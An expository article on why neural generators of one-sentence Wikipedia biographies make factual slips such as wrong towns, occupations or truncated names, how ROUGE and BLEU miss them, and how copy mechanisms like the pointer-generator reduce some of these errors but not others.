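# Factual errors in machine-generated encyclopedia summaries, and whether copying from the source prevents them

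## Kinds of factual slip and the meaning of copying

A machine-generated encyclopedia summary is a short text, often a single sentence, that a computer program writes about the subject of an encyclopedia article. Since the mid-2010s, most research has used neural text generators, which learn to write by adjusting millions of internal numbers until they reproduce human examples well. Their sentences usually read smoothly but often contain small factual errors, such as the wrong birthplace, a related profession or half a surname. An obvious remedy is to let the generator copy such details from its source material instead of composing them. Researchers have tried this with single words, whole names and whole passages, and how much it helps depends a good deal on the kind of error and the kind of copying.

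The source is the text or fact table that a generator summarises. The reference summary is the human-written text used as the model answer in training and scoring. Wikipedia supplies many examples of both, because its articles tend to open with a sentence or paragraph that sums up the rest.

### Three versions of the task

In the simplest version, the generator reads the body of an article and writes a short summary of it. Frefel (2020), in *Summarization Corpora of Wikipedia Articles*, built training data for this from German Wikipedia by using each article's introduction as the reference summary for the rest. Many introductions don't summarise their articles well, so Frefel filtered them by length and by how much wording they shared with the body. Venzin, Deriu and colleagues (2019), in *Fact-aware Abstractive Text Summarization using a Pointer-Generator Network*, worked on similar pairs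 of articles and summaries for a German summarisation contest.

Other systems start from a table. Many Wikipedia biographies have an infobox, a panel of fields and values such as name, birth date and occupation. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) describes a generator trained to write the biography's first sentence from the infobox. The generator can copy fragments from the infobox, but it has to supply the grammar itself because the infobox contains no sentences.

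*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018) describes the system whose input least resembles the finished article. The system writes the introduction to a Wikipedia article from the article's title, the documents it cites and the pages that a web search returns. The search results alone often run to tens of thousands of words, so one stage ranks the paragraphs and another writes from the highest-ranked ones. These sources carry risks that an infobox doesn't. The documents can disagree, and the search can return a page about someone else with the same name.

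### Five ways to get one botanist wrong

In this example, the reference summary for an invented person is "Ingrid Moe Dahl (born 1901 in Bergen, died 1974 in Oslo) was a Norwegian botanist". The source, whether infobox or article, contains all these facts and nothing about her education.

A generator may swap one name for another, writing that Dahl was born in Oslo when the source gives Oslo as the place of her death. It may get an attribute wrong, such as calling her a zoologist, which is easy to miss because the sentence is still plausible. It may shorten her name to "Ingrid Moe", dropping the surname under which readers would look her up, or lengthen it to "Ingrid Moe Dahl Hansen". It may also invent a detail that nothing in the source supports, such as that she studied in Paris.

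*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) collects a longer list of error categories from earlier studies, including errors in named entities (people, places, organisations and other things with proper names), attributes, relations, numbers, pronouns, time and negation. In a one-sentence biography, though, nearly all the content is names, places, dates and attributes. Frefel noticed that German Wikipedia biographies follow the pattern "[First name] [last name] is a [location] [occupation]". A generator that has learned this pattern will almost always get the sentence structure right, so its errors will be in the details that fill the slots.

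The usual division of such errors into intrinsic and extrinsic comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic error adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Researchers call both kinds "hallucination". Later works often base the distinction on contradiction instead. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors cannot be verified against it.

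The two wordings mostly agree. Under both, "born in Oslo" is intrinsic and "studied in Paris" is extrinsic. They disagree on "zoologist", which contradicts the source but is a word from outside it. *GO FIGURE* (2020) classifies a wrong name by whether it occurs in the source, which a computer can check easily. For an attribute like "zoologist", contradiction seems the better test, since anyone with the source can see that the statement is wrong. "Hansen" counts as extrinsic because the source neither gives a married name nor rules one out. "Ingrid Moe" fits neither category well, because its words are correct and in the right order and the error is an omission.

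### Faithful is not the same as true

All of these judgements compare the summary with its source, not with the facts. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything it states, and true if those statements are correct. If Dahl were real and had studied in Paris, the added detail would be true but still unfaithful. If her infobox had misprinted her birth year as 1910, a summary that repeated it would be faithful but false. Copying can at best make a summary faithful, because it also reproduces any errors in the copied text.

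A generated summary can be factually correct without being supported by its source. Maynez and colleagues show a generated summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which the model contradicts the source by writing that Google was founded in 1998, the correct year, when the source gives 2001.

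Researchers disagree on whether adding a true fact that is not in the source counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, label additions "world knowledge" rather than errors if Wikipedia confirms them. An encyclopedia has reason to be stricter, because its statements are supposed to rest on citations and an editor who has only the source cannot tell whether an addition is true.

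Some recent work on chatbots, which often answer without a source document, uses "extrinsic" differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extrinsic errors contradict the training data or external reality. Research on summaries has largely kept the older, source-based sense, which still appears in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026).

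### How a likely word displaces the right one

A neural generator produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the source and the tokens already written. It picks one, usually among the most probable, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

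P(sentence | source) = P(w1 | source) × P(w2 | w1, source) × … × P(wT | w1 … wT−1, source)

The generator uses attention, a set of weights on the source tokens that it recomputes at every step, to focus on different parts of the source. This procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the source.

Suppose a model has generated "Ingrid Moe Dahl (born 1901 in". It should attend to Bergen in the source, but the source also mentions Oslo, and the training biographies may contain far more people born in Oslo. If Oslo gets a probability of 0.45 and Bergen 0.40, a model that always picks the most probable token writes Oslo, and the sentence is just as fluent.

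Two towns can come so close because a neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar words similar vectors. This is mostly an advantage, since what the network learns about "dog" carries over to "cat". In *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016) illustrated the drawback with a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway".

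Frequency then tips the balance. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, took apart the score that a translation system gives each candidate word:

score = (length of word vector) × (length of context vector) × (cosine of the angle between them) + (a constant for the word)

The cosine measures how well the word fits the context, but the length of the word vector tends to grow with the word's frequency in the training text. In one example, an Uzbek sentence quotes Anthony Fauci, and the system translates his name as "James Chan". For the surname, "Fauci" fitted the context better, with a cosine of 0.154 against 0.144 for "Chan". But "Chan" was more common and had a longer vector, which gave it the higher overall score, 13.2 against 12.8. These were translation systems of ten years ago, but summarisers of the period used much the same calculation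 to choose words.

Early generators also had a more basic problem with rare names, because they wrote from a fixed vocabulary. Venzin and colleagues used the 60,000 most frequent tokens. Without some way of copying, these generators could only put a placeholder where a surname was not in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues instead used pieces of words, which a generator can combine into unfamiliar names. The generator can still produce the wrong name, because it can choose a wrong piece at several points. One summary printed by Maynez and colleagues refers to "Zac Goldwin", where the article has Zac Goldsmith. The generator seems to have started the name correctly and finished it incorrectly, though that is a guess about the cause.

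Invented details also come from training. Training rewards the generator for giving each word of the reference summary a high probability, and Maynez and colleagues point out that this need not reward faithfulness. Reference summaries also contain facts that their sources lack. If thousands of them mention where a scientist studied and the matching sources don't, the generator learns to include a place of study and will insert one, such as Paris, even when the source doesn't mention it.

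The model fills the slot using patterns in its training text, which are poor guides to facts about obscure people. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary when no pattern predicts it, as with a birthday. They argue that if 20 per cent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), models learn such facts only through repetition, and facts about a minor botanist are seldom repeated. The whole case for copying is that a summariser doesn't need to recall where Dahl was born, because Bergen is in the source.

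### What copying can mean

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two broad approaches to summarisation. Extractive methods assemble a summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive methods may use words and phrases that are not in the source, as human summaries generally do. Much of the work on names falls between the two, using a generator that composes its own sentence but can also place source tokens directly in the output through a component called a copy mechanism.

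The smallest unit of copying is a single token. Lebret and colleagues label the words of a table by field and position, so that "Dahl" becomes name_3, the third word of the name field. The generator can then learn to open a biography with the words of the name field, even if the surname never appeared in its training data. When the source is running text, See and colleagues' pointer-generator network mixes the probability of writing a word from the vocabulary with the probability of copying one from the source.

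Token copying lets a model produce "Dahl", but the model must still choose which token to copy and when to stop. It may write "born in Oslo" by accurately copying the wrong town, or "Ingrid Moe" by copying two tokens correctly and stopping too early. Copying whole names, with "Ingrid Moe Dahl" as one indivisible unit, prevents the lost surname and makes a stray "Hansen" less likely. It does not by itself prevent the model from confusing Bergen with Oslo, because each is already a complete name.

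Copying a whole sentence preserves more, because "She was born in Bergen in 1901" includes both the town and its role as her birthplace. It is also less flexible, since an encyclopedia's opening sentence combines facts from all over an article, and one copied sentence rarely does that. Extraction can still introduce errors. If "She was born in Oslo" follows a sentence about Dahl's sister, copying it unchanged into a summary of Dahl makes it false, because "she" now refers to Dahl.

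Finding the same word in the source and the summary also doesn't prove copying. The generator may have written "botanist" from its ordinary vocabulary, so counts of shared words measure overlap but not its cause.

### What BLEU and ROUGE count

Most of the early evidence on these systems consists of BLEU and ROUGE scores. Both metrics count n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) to compare the generated text with a reference summary, usually without using the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) explain in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of generated n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 balance that share against the share of the reference's single words or word pairs that the generated text recovers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two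 texts share, allowing gaps.

Every n-gram weighs the same, Wang and colleagues object, so a small change that reverses a fact can drown in the overlap around it. The Dahl sentence makes this easy to work out. Without punctuation it has 15 words and 14 word pairs, and the slips score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Generated version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "born 1901 in Oslo" | 0.93 | 0.86 |
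| Bergen and Oslo exchanged | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| "zoologist" | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "Ingrid Moe" | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| "Ingrid Moe Dahl Hansen" | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| "who studied in Paris" added at the end | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "The Norwegian botanist Ingrid Moe Dahl was born in Bergen in 1901 and died in Oslo in 1974" | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The version with both towns in the wrong place gets a perfect score on ROUGE-1, which ignores word order. The only version without an error ranks last in both columns.

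BLEU normally counts matching runs of up to four words, so a wrong word in mid-sentence lowers the score more. The size of the drop depends on the word's position, however, and not on whether it changes the facts. Writing "Oslo" for "Bergen" breaks four of the sentence's twelve four-word runs, as does the harmless change of "was" to "became", while "zoologist", at the end, breaks only one. Averaging over thousands of summaries makes these differences even smaller. A system that wrote "Oslo" for "Bergen" in one such biography out of ten, and otherwise matched every reference word for word, would lose about two thirds of a point out of 100 on ROUGE-1.

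For years the field had little besides ROUGE for judging summaries. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69 per cent used only ROUGE. See and colleagues suspect that ROUGE rewards safe strategies such as keeping the source's phrasing. When the reference summary shares much of its wording with the source, a model that copies can raise its score even if it puts names in the wrong places.

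## Biographies generated from fact tables, 2016–2017

A fact table is easier for a generator to work from than an article because it already sorts a person's details by role. The generator doesn't have to work out from prose that Dahl was born in Bergen and died in Oslo. In 2016 and 2017, two teams trained neural networks to turn such tables into the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography, and both gave the network a way to copy names. In the examples they published, the networks reproduced names well but were less accurate with occupations. One network described a mycologist as an Australian footballer, and another described a racing driver as a boxer.

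### Two scores for every word

Lebret and colleagues built their dataset, WikiBio, from English Wikipedia as of September 2015. It pairs 728,321 infoboxes with the first sentences of their articles. The average infobox has 53 tokens and the average first sentence has 26, of which only nine or ten also occur in the infobox.

The data contain over 400,000 different words, but the generator's vocabulary holds only the 20,000 most frequent. All the others, including a great many surnames, share a single entry for "unknown". To get round this, the system adds the words of the table to its candidates for the next word and gives every candidate two scores:

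score of a word = vocabulary score + field score

The vocabulary score measures how well the word itself fits at this point in the sentence. The field score measures how well its place in the table fits, for example "second word of the name field", and is zero for a word that isn't in the table. The system adds the two scores and raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the total to get the word's weight, then divides by the sum of all candidates' weights to get its probability. A field score of 5 multiplies a word's weight by e⁵, or about 148.

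The team's own illustration is a man called John Doe. The word "doe" is missing from the vocabulary, but the table labels it name_2. Suppose the system has just written "john" and has only three candidates, with scores made up for the example:

| Next word | Vocabulary score | Field score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doe (name_2) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| opening bracket | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
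| smith | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.04 |

If the model used only vocabulary scores, it would choose the bracket and omit the man's surname. Adding the field score makes it choose name_2 instead, so the surname, which is not in its vocabulary, appears as spelled in the table.

Lebret and colleagues plotted these scores for one real infobox and found that the system tended strongly to finish a field once it had started it. That should help prevent clipped names such as "Ingrid Moe". It should also make swapped towns rarer, since Bergen and Oslo have different labels, but the team didn't measure either effect.

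### How much BLEU owed to copying

The best version without copying scored 4.17 BLEU on a scale of 100. Adding copying raised the score to 26.6, and adding what the team call global conditioning raised it to 34.7, the best result with copying. Global conditioning gives the model, at every step, the table's fields and the words in them, in addition to the table positions of the words it has just written.

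The 22-point gain in BLEU shows that copying helped the system reproduce words that the reference summary shares with the table, but not whether the rest of the sentence became more accurate. BLEU counts runs of words that match the reference, so a system that can't write a surname loses several matches at the start of the sentence.

A cleaner test on the same data comes from Bao, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Table-to-Text*. They built a stronger network and then removed its copying while leaving the rest in place. At each step the full network computes a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that divides the probability between two ways of producing a word:

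P(word) = g × P(copying it from a table cell) + (1 − g) × P(writing it from the vocabulary)

The full network scored 40.26, and the version without copying scored 36.88. Copying added 3.4 points, compared with 22 in 2016. Even without copying, the newer network beat the best 2016 system that used it. Much of the earlier gain probably reflects how poorly the 2016 network performed without copying.

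Bao and colleagues attribute the small gap to sentence length. WikiBio sentences average 26 words, so a few rare names have little effect on the score. On their own dataset of Wikipedia table rows, where sentences average 14 words, removing the copy mechanism cut BLEU from 37.90 to 5.41. For a sentence about the actor Abe Forsythe in the film *Ned*, the network without copying produced "played in" and the year 2003, but put unknown-word markers in place of the actor and the film.

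A biography can lose a name just as completely with only a small drop in BLEU. If an unknown-word marker replaces "Dahl" in the 15-word reference summary about her, the sentence still scores 0.82 out of 1. The 3.4 points on WikiBio may therefore hide many missing surnames, but nobody counted them.

Copying also made another kind of error possible. For a table row about New Zealand's victory in the 2011 Freedom Cup, the network wrote that New Zealand was "the winner of 1-1". It had copied a cell from the column of matches won instead of the cup's name from the caption. This is the same kind of error as copying Oslo as Dahl's birthplace, but with a table as the source.

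### A mycologist who played for Carlton

Frederick Parker-Rhodes was an English scholar who worked on fungi, plant diseases, languages and computing. Lebret and colleagues printed what four of their systems wrote from his infobox, which listed his fields of work but gave no occupation as such. All four systems could copy, and all four got his name right, hyphen included. They then described him as follows:

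| System | Description of Parker-Rhodes |
|---|---|
| Word-count model with table slots | English cricketer |
| Neural network, no global conditioning | Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton |
| Neural network that also uses the list of fields | "an english mycology and plant pathology, mathematics at the university of uk" |
| Neural network that also uses the words in those fields | British computer scientist known for computational linguistics |

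The footballer is a good example of an invented detail. Lebret and colleagues explain that the network had no occupation to copy, so it used the most common one on Wikipedia for someone who has died. It then added Carlton and its league, presumably because they often come next in biographies of Australian footballers. It also started to date his career, but printed placeholder letters where the decades should be.

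The third description has a different kind of error. Mycology, plant pathology and mathematics are all in the table, but the network put them where a biography needs a person's profession. Only the last version produced a sensible description. Both it and the version that produced the footballer could copy, but only the last version had global conditioning.

The neural networks copied the birth and death dates from the infobox, which gave 21 November 1914 and 2 March 1987. The reference summary, taken from the same Wikipedia article, had 21 March 1914 and 21 November 1987. Lebret and colleagues suggest that a contributor had edited one place and not the other. The infobox was right, since *The Times* published his obituary on 11 March 1987, eight months before the death date in the reference. BLEU still penalized the correct dates because they didn't match the reference.

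The training method also penalized a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong "a" or "the", as the team pointed out in their conclusion. They called for a way to evaluate factual accuracy beyond BLEU and ROUGE, but didn't attempt one.

### Placeholders for the name

The second system did get a small check of this kind. Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as pairs of a slot and a value, such as "occupation: squash player". They used the 15 most common slots, kept only people with at least six facts, and trained a network on about 400,000 pairs of facts and first sentences. The network takes the facts as input in one long string.

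This system can copy only the person's name. In the training sentences, placeholders replace words from the article's title, with TITLE0 for the first word, TITLE1 for the second, and so on. The network learns to write "TITLE0 TITLE1 (born …", and a program fills in the real name afterwards. Each placeholder stands for a position in the name, whereas placeholders in some later systems stand for a type of thing, such as a town. The network has to produce everything else, including dates, places and occupations, from a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

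The network sometimes starts a sentence with a word outside that vocabulary. The program then replaces each unknown token at the start with the first word of the title. This is a reasonable guess, since Wikipedia biographies open with a name, but that name is often fuller than the one in the title, so the rule could also introduce an error. If the extra forenames are rare, the training sentence begins with two unknown tokens followed by TITLE1. A network that repeated this pattern for someone listed as "Ingrid Dahl" would produce "Ingrid Ingrid Dahl". This is an inference from the rule, and Chisholm and colleagues print no such case.

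They trained two versions. The plain one learns to reproduce the reference summary from the facts. The other also has what the team call an autoencoding objective, which adds a second network that runs in reverse. It reads the sentence that the first network has just written and tries to reconstruct the original facts from it. Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

total error = error in the sentence + error in the reconstructed facts

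If the sentence leaves out the date of birth, the second network can't easily recover it, and the total error rises. This error corrects the first network only indirectly, because that network selects a single word at each step and the training method can't trace an error back through those selections. Instead, the two networks share many of their parameters, so training the second to link text and facts also changes the first.

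In principle, this should reduce omissions more than inventions. A sentence that gives all of Dahl's facts and adds that she studied in Paris still contains everything the reverse network needs.

### A racing driver, a pianist and fifty people

Bob Cortner was an American racing driver who died at Indianapolis in 1959. His Wikidata entry lists him as a Formula One driver, and every sentence about him correctly gives his birth date as 16 April 1927. The template in the comparison is a fixed sentence pattern with gaps for the facts.

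| Writer | Name | Died | Description | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Robert Charles Cortner | 19 May 1959 | American automobile racing driver from Redlands, California | reference |
| Template | Bob Cortner | 19 May 1959 | Formula One driver from the United States of America | 47.7 |
| Plain network | Bob Cortner | 19 May 2005 | American professional boxer | 45.7 |
| Autoencoding network | Robert Cortner | 19 May 1959 | American racecar driver | 58.8 |

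The plain network copied the name correctly, but in the text it composed, it extended Cortner's life by 46 years and gave him the wrong sport. Its BLEU score is still only two points below that of the template, which makes no errors. The autoencoding network wrote "Robert", which is his real first name but appears nowhere in the input. The network could only have inferred it from the usual link between Bob and Robert, and the same inference would be wrong for a Bob whose given name is not Robert.

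Joseph "Flip" Nuñez was a jazz pianist, but Wikidata listed him only as a jazz musician. The plain network described him as a trumpeter, and the autoencoding network described him as a drummer. Both sentences scored 29.1. The template's sentence correctly described him as a jazz musician from the United States of America but scored 15.0.

To find out how common such inventions were, Chisholm and colleagues checked the sentences about 50 people by hand, marking which facts each sentence expressed and whether they agreed with Wikidata. Precision is the share of expressed facts that agree, and recall is the share of the available facts that the sentence expresses correctly. The BLEU scores in the last column come from a separate, much larger test.

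| Writer | Precision | Recall | Facts per sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 21.1 |
| Plain network | 0.96 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Autoencoding network | 0.93 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.61 | 6.1 | reference |

Ranking the three systems by BLEU reverses their order by precision. The autoencoding objective raised recall, as expected from a penalty on omissions, but precision fell. At about five facts per sentence, the autoencoding network's precision of 0.93 means roughly one unsupported or wrong fact in every three sentences, compared with one in every five or six for the plain network. Over 50 people, that is a difference of about nine facts, too few to be confident that the autoencoding network was less accurate.

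Wikipedia's own sentences had the lowest precision, at 0.81. The check compares each sentence with Wikidata, so a fact counts against the sentence if Wikidata lacks it or disagrees with it, even if the fact is true. For instance, Wikidata gives the squash player Mathias Tuomi's birthday as 3 September 1985, while the Wikipedia sentence gives 30 September.

### Templates, or copying everything

Chisholm and colleagues wrote the template in this comparison after looking at the most frequent patterns in the training sentences. It reads roughly "[name], born on [date] in [place], died on [date] in [place], is a [occupation] from [country]". Optional parts drop out when a fact is missing, which gives 48 variants. The program copies every fact and people chose all the connecting words in advance, so its precision is perfect because it cannot invent facts.

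This guarantee holds only if the words between the slots are fixed. The word-count model that described Parker-Rhodes as a cricketer also had slots for table words, but it chose the surrounding words by how often they followed one another in training. This allowed it to complete "was an English …" with "cricketer", an ordinary word rather than one copied from the table.

Even a fixed template copies the oddities of its source. The British actor Barry Mackay's entry is titled "Barry Mackay (actor)" to distinguish him from others of that name, and the template copied the bracketed word into its sentence.

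In a test using biographies of 82 people, paid online workers compared pairs of sentences and picked the one they preferred. They chose the autoencoding network's sentence over the template's for 62 per cent of the people, and the template's over the plain network's for 65 per cent. They preferred Wikipedia's sentence to the template's for 61 per cent and to the autoencoding network's for 60 per cent, though this last result could be due to chance.

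The template's style explains part of this. "A Formula One driver from the United States of America" is a clumsy way to write "an American racing driver", and template sentences averaged 21 words, compared with 19 for the autoencoding network, while giving about the same number of facts. The template also includes places of birth and death whenever it has them. In the 50-person sample, Wikipedia's editors gave the birthplace in a third of the sentences where it was available and never gave the place of death.

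The workers were also choosing between sentences without being told to check them against the facts, so they could prefer a fluent invention because it was specific. To someone who has never heard of Flip Nuñez, "jazz drummer" looks more informative than "jazz musician".

One later study did put the table in front of the raters. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, used 1,100 WikiBio tables and asked raters to weigh naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness. Their instructions were to count any information missing from the table as a fault, even if it was true. The researchers converted the choices into a scale on which a higher score means that raters preferred the system more often:

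| Writer | Score |
|---|---|
| Neural network that can copy single words | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia | 0.20 |
| Neural network with attention | −0.12 |
| Template | −0.19 |
| Neural network without attention | −0.28 |

The template still did poorly, so its low standing can't be due only to readers being unable to see the errors. A pointer-generator, a network that mixes writing with copying, came first. It even beat Wikipedia's sentences, which often break the rule about extra information. This result is better evidence for copying than BLEU provides, but the rating combines three qualities and doesn't count wrong facts.

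### References that go beyond the table

The first sentences of Wikipedia biographies often contain facts missing from the infobox, because editors don't write from it. Dhingra and colleagues asked three workers per example whether a reader could infer everything in the reference summary from the table. For 62 per cent of WikiBio references, the majority said no. The workers agreed only moderately, partly because they differed on what counts as a reasonable inference, so the figure is approximate.

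Such references can teach a network to invent an instrument for Nuñez, just as they could teach it to invent Dahl's studies in Paris. If thousands of references contain "pianist", "trumpeter" or "drummer" where the facts include only "jazz musician", the network learns to name a likely instrument and gives a low probability to "jazz musician", the only description the facts support.

The same references also distort the scoring. Dhingra and colleagues use the example of Michael Dahlquist, whose reference summary calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. His infobox lists Seattle as his birthplace but doesn't mention the band. They made up three sentences and scored each against that reference. The one that falsely puts him in "the California band Grateful Dead" gets a BLEU score of 0.79. The one that calls him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which the table supports, gets 0.73,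 and the one that calls him simply a drummer gets 0.71. The false sentence scores highest because it has the same structure as the reference.

If extra facts in the references cause networks to generate unsupported facts, a network that can distinguish clean examples from noisy ones should generate fewer of them. Filippova (2020) tested this on WikiBio in *Controlled Hallucinations* without changing the network's architecture. She estimated how far each reference went beyond its table, sorted the examples into five grades, and put a tag for the grade in front of each table during training. When generating, she always used the tag for the cleanest grade.

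She estimated the noise in two ways. The simpler one is the share of the reference's words that are missing from the table:

noise = 1 − (different words in both reference and table) ÷ (different words in the reference)

For Nuñez, the result is 0.64, because 9 of the 14 different words in his Wikipedia sentence do not occur in his Wikidata facts. The measure is crude because "was" and "an" count against the sentence as much as "pianist" does.

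The other estimate compares two networks, one that takes the table as input and one trained only on the sentences. If the table gives the month of birth, the network with the table should predict the month better. But if the reference calls someone a French writer and the table gives the occupation but no nationality, the network with the table will predict "writer" too early, and the sentence-only network will give "French" a higher probability. A word counts as noise when the sentence-only network gives it the higher probability and the network with the table fails to predict it.

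Raters then judged 200 sentences from each system:

| System | Fully faithful | Table cells covered per sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 51% | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| With tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| With tags from the two networks | 66% | 4.5 | 36.1 |
| Earlier system with the best BLEU | 41% | 4.7 | 45.4 |

The tags raised faithfulness by 15 to 25 percentage points, and with the second kind the sentences covered as much of the table as before. Since the network and the training sentences stayed the same, this is strong evidence that training on the references had caused the network to invent facts. Copying did not contribute to the gain. Discarding the noisy examples worked less well. A network trained on the cleanest fifth of the data scored only 31.9 BLEU and, on an automatic measure, conveyed less of the table.

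The effect of copying itself on invention is harder to isolate. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) had people check 500 WikiBio sentences from each of several systems. A pointer-generator was faithful in 79.6 per cent of cases, while three other existing systems scored between 66.4 and 75.6 per cent. Tian and colleagues say the lead is "probably" due to copying, and they are right to be cautious because the systems also differ in other ways. The standard was also lenient, since a statement passed if either the fact table or the reference supported it. The system that scored 66.4 per cent here scored 41 per cent in the table above, where raters could accept only the fact table and ordinary background knowledge as support.

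One of their examples shows that copying cannot supply a fact missing from the infobox. The infobox of Frank Lino, a member of a New York crime family, has his birth date, his birthplace and a caption reading "FBI surveillance photo". The pointer-generator reproduced his name, birth date and birthplace correctly but called him "an American criminal defense attorney". The infobox listed no occupation, so the model generated one, perhaps because of the mention of the FBI.

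Tian and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the network mainly on words it produced while drawing on the table and words that would fit almost any biography, such as "born" and "is". Their version wrote only that Lino "is an American". Adding the method to the pointer-generator raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent, but the sentences were shorter and covered slightly less of the table. They doubt that the references alone explain the invented details, because networks still produce such details after researchers have cleaned the references.

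Current large language models can put a set of facts into words when prompted, so they don't need to learn the task from WikiBio's sentences. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine freely downloadable models facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. They then used another language model, whose ratings they had compared with human ones, to check the outputs for errors. In the largest models, invented information, wrong entities and reversed relations each appeared in about 1 per cent of outputs or fewer. The smallest models invented information in 4 to 13 per cent of outputs, depending on the kind of input.

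Some of the facts were deliberately false, to test whether a model would use its input or what it had learned in training. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The model Llama 4 Scout was instructed to keep every value exactly as given, but it wrote 1620, the year the battle took place. Its sentence was historically correct but unfaithful to the input, whereas a template would have copied 2013.

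## The pointer-generator network and names in news summaries

A model that summarises running text has no field labels. It has to reproduce names it may never have seen in training and attach each one to the right event. The pointer-generator network, which See and colleagues published in 2017, helps far more with the first task than with the second. They built it for news, and much of the evidence on its accuracy comes from news. Copying removed most of the factual errors that annotators counted on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, but made little difference on BBC articles with a different kind of reference summary.

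### How the network mixes writing and copying

See and colleagues started from a network that can't copy, which they used as their baseline. Its encoder reads the article and turns each token i into a vector, h_i, that reflects the token and its context. Its decoder, which writes the summary, keeps a vector of its own, s_t, which changes at every step t. The network gives each article token a score and converts the scores into attention:

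e_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b)

a_i = exp(e_i) ÷ (sum of exp(e_j) over all article tokens j)

Training sets the values of v, W_h, W_s and b. The attention weights a_i are all positive and add up to 1. The network uses them to compute the context vector, a weighted average of the token vectors. It then uses the context vector and s_t to compute P_vocab, a probability for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The baseline chooses words using P_vocab alone, so it can only print an unknown-word marker for a name outside the vocabulary.

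The pointer-generator uses the same attention weights a second time, as probabilities of copying. At each step it also computes a generation probability, p_gen, which sets the balance between writing and copying:

p_gen = σ(w_h · context vector + w_s · s_t + w_x · x_t + b_ptr)

Here x_t is the vector of the previous word in the summary, the w's and b_ptr are more values set by training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of a word w is then

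P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (sum of the attention on w)

The sum covers every place where w occurs in the article. A surname outside the vocabulary has a P_vocab of zero but can still be chosen through the second term. The copying mechanism adds 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million.

Training raises P(w) for each word of the reference summary, without labels showing which words to copy. If the next word is "Bergen" and the vocabulary lacks it, P(w) can rise only through a lower p_gen or more attention on "Bergen" in the source, so the network learns to copy rare names.

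See and colleagues also added coverage, because the network tended to repeat itself. Coverage is a running total of the attention that each article token has received so far. The network takes this total into account when it scores the tokens, and training adds a penalty for returning to the same ones:

penalty = sum over all tokens of the smaller of (attention now) and (total so far)

When a token gets another 0.5 of attention, it adds 0.5 to the penalty if its earlier total was 0.9, but only 0.1 if its earlier total was 0.1. The penalty removed nearly all the repetition.

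### Copying the wrong town

Suppose the network is summarising an article about Dahl and has just written "born in". Let p_gen be 0.2, so copying gets most of the weight. The attention is 0.5 on Oslo and 0.3 on Bergen. Oslo has a P_vocab of 0.10, and Bergen is not in the vocabulary.

| Next word | By writing | By copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.42 |
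| Bergen | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All other words together | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.34 |

The network copies "Oslo" from the source and spells it correctly. The error comes from the attention. The vocabulary has little effect, since Oslo would still lead Bergen by 0.40 to 0.24 without it. If the two towns' combined attention stayed at 0.8, Bergen would need just over 0.41 to come out ahead.

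The baseline could not have written "Bergen", so copying makes the right answer possible. But the formula has no term for whether a town is a birthplace or a place of death, and adding up the attention over every occurrence can give the wrong town more weight. If Dahl spent her career in Oslo and the article mentions Oslo three times, with a weight of 0.15 each time, the total of 0.45 exceeds the single weight of 0.40 on Bergen.

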